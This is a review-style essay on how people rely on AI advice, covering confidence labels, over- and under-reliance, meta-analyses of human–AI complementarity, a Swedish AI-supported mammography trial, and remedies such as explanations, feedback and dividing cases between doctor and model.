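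In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. The participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot test had solved about 26% alone. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label fit the advice (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), and by 2 points where the label was misleading (low when it was right, high when it was wrong).

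In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people whose first answer was wrong mostly accepted correct advice when it was labelled high-confidence and mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence. People whose first answer was right mostly kept it, even when wrong advice came with high confidence. These results show how people use confidence labels, but they don't compare a calibrated model with a miscalibrated one. Fregosi and colleagues call advice "calibrated" if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" otherwise. Even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, all of which would count as miscalibrated under this definition, and every participant saw both kinds of advice from the same system.

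### Relying too little and too much

Researchers have names for both kinds of failure. Automation bias usually means following an automated aid when it is wrong, or missing something because the aid did not point it out. Agarwal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean giving a model's evidence more weight than one's own. Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015, is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. People behaved in much the same way when Li and colleagues told them about a model's faulty confidence.

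These findings are compatible, partly because people adjust their reliance to what they believe about themselves and the model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave an AI's recommendations more weight if they believed it was accurate and less if they were confident in their own initial opinion. This rule is reasonable, but it fails when either belief is wrong. A radiologist with years of training may be too sure of her own reading of a scan and revise it too little after seeing the model's prediction. Someone who barely remembers a film has almost no opinion of their own, and defers too much to a chatbot if they overestimate its accuracy.

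Data from the same 227 radiologists provide some support for this. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate alone, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the model. Among those with similar gaps, the less accurate ones gained more, as we would expect if they had more to learn from it. These are correlations, so they don't show that correcting a radiologist's self-confidence would increase the benefit.

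The choice of cases also determines which failure an experiment can detect. Someone who follows a model in a random half of disagreements will seem to rely on it too little if the model is right in all of them, and too much if it is wrong in all of them. In the film experiments, the advice was almost never right, so participants had few chances to wrongly reject it. The radiologists' model was more accurate than most of them, so relying on it less usually made their judgments less accurate.

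The form of the advice probably matters too. A radiologist can revise an estimate from 50% to 46%, but someone asked for the colour of a uniform can only accept or reject the chatbot's answer. A reader can see from a probability of 40% that the model is unsure, whereas the language model in the film experiments gave a definite answer. That answer also gave people an obvious candidate when they had none in mind.

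People may be less willing to adopt another answer once they have committed to their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of research on advice, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. In the film and puzzle experiments, by contrast, people could read the chatbot's answer before forming their own. Some of the apparent difference may come from how researchers measure people's responses to advice, since the puzzle experiments had no first answers to compare with the final ones.

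The same people can also rely on a model too little and be misled by it. von Felten and colleagues asked lay people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, and told them that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant used two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and one trained mostly on dengue. The researchers selected cases so that both models were right half the time.

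When participants' first answer was wrong and the model's advice was correct, they switched to the advice only 12% of the time with the dengue-heavy model, compared with 55% with the balanced model. Yet the dengue-heavy model's advice made participants more likely to diagnose dengue. Over successive rounds, they chose dengue more often even in their first answers. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model reinforced people's tendency to neglect base rates.

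The rejections may have been more sensible than they look, because someone who knows that a disease is very rare has good reason to doubt a model that keeps diagnosing it, even if the model turns out to be right. The experiment's cases did not match the rates that participants had been told. With the balanced model, the cases were spread evenly over the three diseases, so a participant who took the description of dengue seriously would have done worse. The drift in first answers is harder to defend, because the participants' only new evidence about how common dengue was came from the model's repeated diagnoses.

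## When do people with a model decide better than either alone?

In the earlier pneumonia example, the doctor judges 800 patients correctly on her own and 870 with the model, but would judge 900 correctly if she always followed it. The model helps her, but the two together do worse than the model alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital mainly needs to know whether she does better with the model than without it. If the hospital can choose between a doctor, a model and both together, it needs to know whether the two together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

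### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, a model alone and the two together. Some scored accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted all the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

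People with a model did much better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a model would outscore about 74% of people without one. But people with a model did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the model (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the model, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the model outperformed people, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one paper, which used the same design and equally accurate models:

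| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. The bird result supports this. Someone who switches to the model's answer in a random share of disagreements can't do better than the person or the model alone, whichever is more accurate, so people who reached 90% accuracy must have recognised some of the model's mistakes. People could have got the hotel result without this skill, since following the model in a random 78% of disagreements would also make them right 69% of the time.

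But the model helped people more with the hotel reviews, by 14 percentage points compared with 9 for the birds. Even with its help, they did worse than the model alone because they had started 18 points behind it. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so a strong model may have greatly improved that person's decisions even when the two together did worse than the model alone.

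About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and the average for these was −0.27. For tasks such as writing or making images, the average was 0.19, but this could be due to chance because there were only 34 results. Showing the model's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference to either comparison.

The average result across experiments is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court, because about 98% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. Researchers also chose the tasks, and few resembled a doctor's daily work with a familiar tool.

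### What later evidence adds

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They recorded how each experiment in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis worked. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results.

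| Condition | Average g against the better party | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback seemed to matter most when the model also gave explanations, perhaps because people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. But only 24 results involved both, and none of the experiments compared people who got feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't.

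A difference between the experiments could therefore explain the pattern. At least 36 of the 98 results with feedback come from one paper, by Bansal and colleagues, which included the law school questions described earlier. The model there was about as accurate as the participants, so they didn't have to make up for being less accurate before they could beat it. Berger and colleagues still found an effect in the same direction when they controlled for other features of the experiments, but they controlled for these one at a time, so a combination of them could still explain the pattern.

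The shortfall also appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and summarise experiments with generative models, and their October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with a model again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the model did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the model alone, so they could not detect complementarity. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. However, the new analysis shares almost no studies with the old one, and errors by the agents would be unlikely to reproduce the same pattern.

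Conversation may work better than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed ChatBench, in which 667 people answered questions first alone and then while chatting with a language model. After adjusting for question difficulty, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. Copying Llama's answers could not have produced the 16-point gain, because Llama alone was right 39% of the time and people alone were right 55.5% of the time. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone.

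Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to Bansal and colleagues' data, in which 1,621 people saw a model's answer with an explanation but could not reply. People with the model did worse than people alone on every question the model got wrong. People with the model achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement possible if they had always known whether to choose their own answer or the model's.

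Their evidence that people with GPT-4o do better than either alone is less secure. They put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71%, but Kong and colleagues, using the same collection of data, put it at 88%, slightly above what people achieved with its help. Whether people with GPT-4o beat the model therefore depends on how researchers measure the model alone. If the lower figure understates what GPT-4o could do in a conversation, it could solve some of the questions it was counted as unable to solve. The result for Llama is harder to attribute to measurement, because the model's measured accuracy was so far below people's.

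### A screening programme that assigns readers

The best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. With AI, radiologists found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

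The system advised the radiologists and also determined how many of them read each examination. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, it gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with marks on suspicious areas. They also had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

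| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each one | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

In the interim results, radiologists did 46,345 readings for the AI group and 83,231 for the other, a reduction of 44%. Assigning readers by score saved so much work because only 7% of examinations had a score of 10, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. Lång and colleagues also intended the scores to make radiologists less likely to call a woman back after a low score and more alert after a high one. They expected knowledge of the risk to have this effect, much as a different base rate should change how a doctor interprets the same shadow.

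The radiologists still made the decision, and they called back only 416 of the 2,875 women with a high score of 10. Half of the women they called back had cancer. Calling back everyone with that score would have added 2,459 women, most of them probably healthy. This suggests the radiologists contributed something, but a fair comparison would need a model that called back as many women as they did. The trial had no group in which the model decided alone.

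The trial compared whole procedures, so the effect of assigning readers cannot be separated from the effect of advising them. It also provides little evidence about individual reliance, because the radiologists saw the score without first recording their own judgement. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the advice did not bias radiologists harmfully, but the rate could also stay the same if good and bad changes cancelled out, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment.

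The increase in cancers found at screening was larger than the drop in later diagnoses. Cancers diagnosed between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, and the uncertainty range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Counting cancers found both at screening and afterwards, the totals were about 7.9 and 6.7 per 1,000. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so unless chance explains the difference, some of the extra cancers found in the AI group would otherwise have surfaced only after the trial's follow-up, or never. The result is still very good for a hospital short of radiologists, because the procedure found more cancers with far fewer readings.

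### Changing what people see

Most proposed remedies keep the model as an adviser and change what it shows. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested whether people use a calibrated probability better when it appears as a frequency. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 photos of skin lesions, three of which showed cancer. They answered first, then saw the model's answer and could change theirs. Each group saw the model's answer with either no confidence level, the model's original confidence percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a sentence describing how many of 100 similar lesions the model would get right.

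Only people in the frequency group switched more often when the model was more confident. But they were no better at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no confidence. When the model was wrong and their own first answer was right, they switched in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for those who saw no confidence. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

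The frequency display also used different wording. For the same lesion, the group with calibrated percentages saw "AI Confidence: 72", while the frequency group read that the model would call 72 of 100 such lesions benign and be correct for 51 of those 72. This is confusing, since a calibrated model that gives a lesion a 72% chance of being benign should be correct for about 72 of 100 similar ones. But the wording at least showed people that the number was about how often the model is right, which may have helped them more than the change from percentages to frequencies.

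Across all four groups, people were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after the advice, while the model was right 80% of the time. By that measure there was no complementarity. The costs of the errors could change the verdict:

| | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People's first answers | 32 | 321 |
| People with the model | 34 | 215 |
| The model's answers, repeated for 50 people | 50 | 100 |

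People with the model did better than either people or the model alone if a missed cancer is between about 7 and 53 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model missed one or two of the three cancers. The table assumes it missed one. If it missed two, the lower limit would fall from 7 to 2.5. Three cancers are far too few to justify recommending such a tool, but the example shows that complementarity depends on the decision threshold as well as on accuracy.

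Studies disagree about whether explanations from the model help. The 2024 meta-analysis found no effect, while *AutoAnalysis* found that people improved more over working alone when the model gave explanations. Haag (2026) also describes earlier findings as inconsistent. This may be because an explanation helps only if it looks different when the model is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared types of support on two kinds of task. In the first, 100 students tried to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the model was right on six out of ten. Students alone were right 24.6% of the time, and those who saw the model's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities made no detectable difference.

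In the second, 80 students answered law school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5, again on questions chosen so that it was right on six out of ten:

| What students saw with the model's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
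| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's own explanations helped students both to follow its good answers and to correct its bad ones. Students who saw these explanations reached 72.5% accuracy and were the only group to do better than the model's 60%. The experiment had no group of students working alone, so it doesn't strictly establish complementarity, but the other groups' low accuracy makes it unlikely that unaided students would have done as well.

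Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the support to the task. They suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a visual pattern. The model used for the puzzles often spread its probability over several options, while the one used for the law school questions often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Because the two experiments used different models, we can't tell how much of this contrast came from the task. Before choosing a display, a designer could use past cases to check which of the available signals differ most between the model's right and wrong answers.

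### Answering first, self-confidence and feedback

Other remedies change what people do before they see the advice, or what they learn afterwards. Having people answer first gives researchers a record of their unaided judgement, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. Cao and colleagues cite older experiments in which delaying the advice reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting rearrest, people who answered first were not clearly more accurate.

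One risk is that people defend an answer once they have given it. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing a conflicting answer from the model. They adopted the model's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. Keeping an answer more often when confident is sensible only if confident first answers are more often right. Seeing the model's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

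If people weigh advice by their own confidence, correcting that confidence should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, first compared three ways of correcting it with no model involved. Asking people to consider why the opposite answer might be right improved their calibration, but they found it demanding. Feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy also improved calibration, and people did not find it demanding. Having people bet on their answers did not clearly improve calibration.

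They then gave this feedback to 57 people before an income-prediction task and withheld it from another 60. Both groups had a model's help. Those given feedback rejected correct advice less often than the others, but accepted wrong advice about as often. Their final accuracy was higher than the model's 75%, but this was not clearly complementarity, because their first answers were already right 78% of the time and seeing the advice brought no statistically clear improvement. The feedback had apparently made them better at the task itself, so most of their advantage over the model did not come from using its advice well.

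People with feedback also more often followed whichever party was more confident. This helped when the model's confidence matched its correctness and hurt when it didn't. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, following the more confident party isn't guaranteed to work even when both parties are calibrated.

Feedback on outcomes is a more promising remedy, because people can learn from it about the model as well as about themselves. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets that recorded every case in order. Participants learned to follow a better model more closely over time, but only when the task offered some signal of when to do so. Similarly, the doctor in the earlier example could learn from outcomes that the model is usually right about sharp images, but only if sharpness is in fact a sign that the model is right.

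Few experiments have so far tested the effect of feedback directly. Shaw and Nave gave people feedback and payment together, and Li and colleagues combined feedback with a warning about the model's confidence, so neither experiment isolates what feedback does. Feedback would also work more slowly in a hospital than in a laboratory. A participant who learns the answer after each puzzle gets feedback 30 times in an hour, whereas a radiologist who clears a mammogram may wait two years to find out that she missed a cancer.

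### Advising or dividing the cases

A different approach is to decide in advance which cases the model should handle and which the person should. Suppose the doctor and the model judge 1,000 scans, and the model is better on sharp images while she is better on blurred ones:

| | Doctor right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| 700 sharp images | 595 | 665 |
| 300 blurred images | 240 | 210 |
| All 1,000 | 835 | 875 |

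If the model decides the sharp images and the doctor decides the blurred ones, they are right about 905 patients, more than either would be alone. Nobody has to weigh two opinions on the same image, so overlap between their evidence does no harm. To divide the work this way, a hospital only needs to know how accurate the doctor and the model are on each kind of image, not how often they make the same mistakes.

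Good's theorem implies that an ideal decision-maker who saw the model's answer for every scan would expect to do at least as well as under a strict division of scans between doctor and model. The doctor may know something that shows the model is wrong about some sharp images, and a strict division leaves that knowledge unused. Having the model advise the doctor is therefore better in principle, but it works only if the doctor can recognise at least some of the model's mistakes without overruling too many of its correct answers. Dividing the cases requires less of the doctor, but the institution must find a feature, visible before anyone decides, that separates the cases the doctor handles better from those the model handles better.

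Few experiments have tested dividing the work between people and models. Only three in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect in those three, compared with whichever of the two did better alone, was g = 0.22, but the uncertainty range ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without. However, this is a correlation across different experiments, and the division of labour could mean handling either different parts of one task or different cases.

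Cohen and colleagues calculated how often a rule for choosing between the student's answer and the model's would have been right on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the model's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves, and 60% for the model alone. No students worked under the rule, and the researchers devised it after the experiment, so its advantage may shrink on new puzzles. The rule also works only if the model's probabilities fall when it is likely to be wrong, and ChatGPT-5's often did not on the law school questions.

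A division can also leave every final decision with a person. The Swedish trial assigned one radiologist to read most women's mammograms and two to read those of women at highest risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, by Dembrower and colleagues, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. The AI could therefore flag a missed cancer without influencing the first two readings.

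A strict division also means that no doctor reads the sharp images, so nobody will notice if doctors become better at them than the model, or if a new scanner makes the model worse. The hospital can catch such changes by having doctors read a random sample of those images without seeing the model's answers, then checking both against the patients' outcomes. A doctor who makes every final decision can divide the images in a similar way, following the model on sharp ones unless she has strong evidence against it and relying mainly on her own reading of blurred ones.
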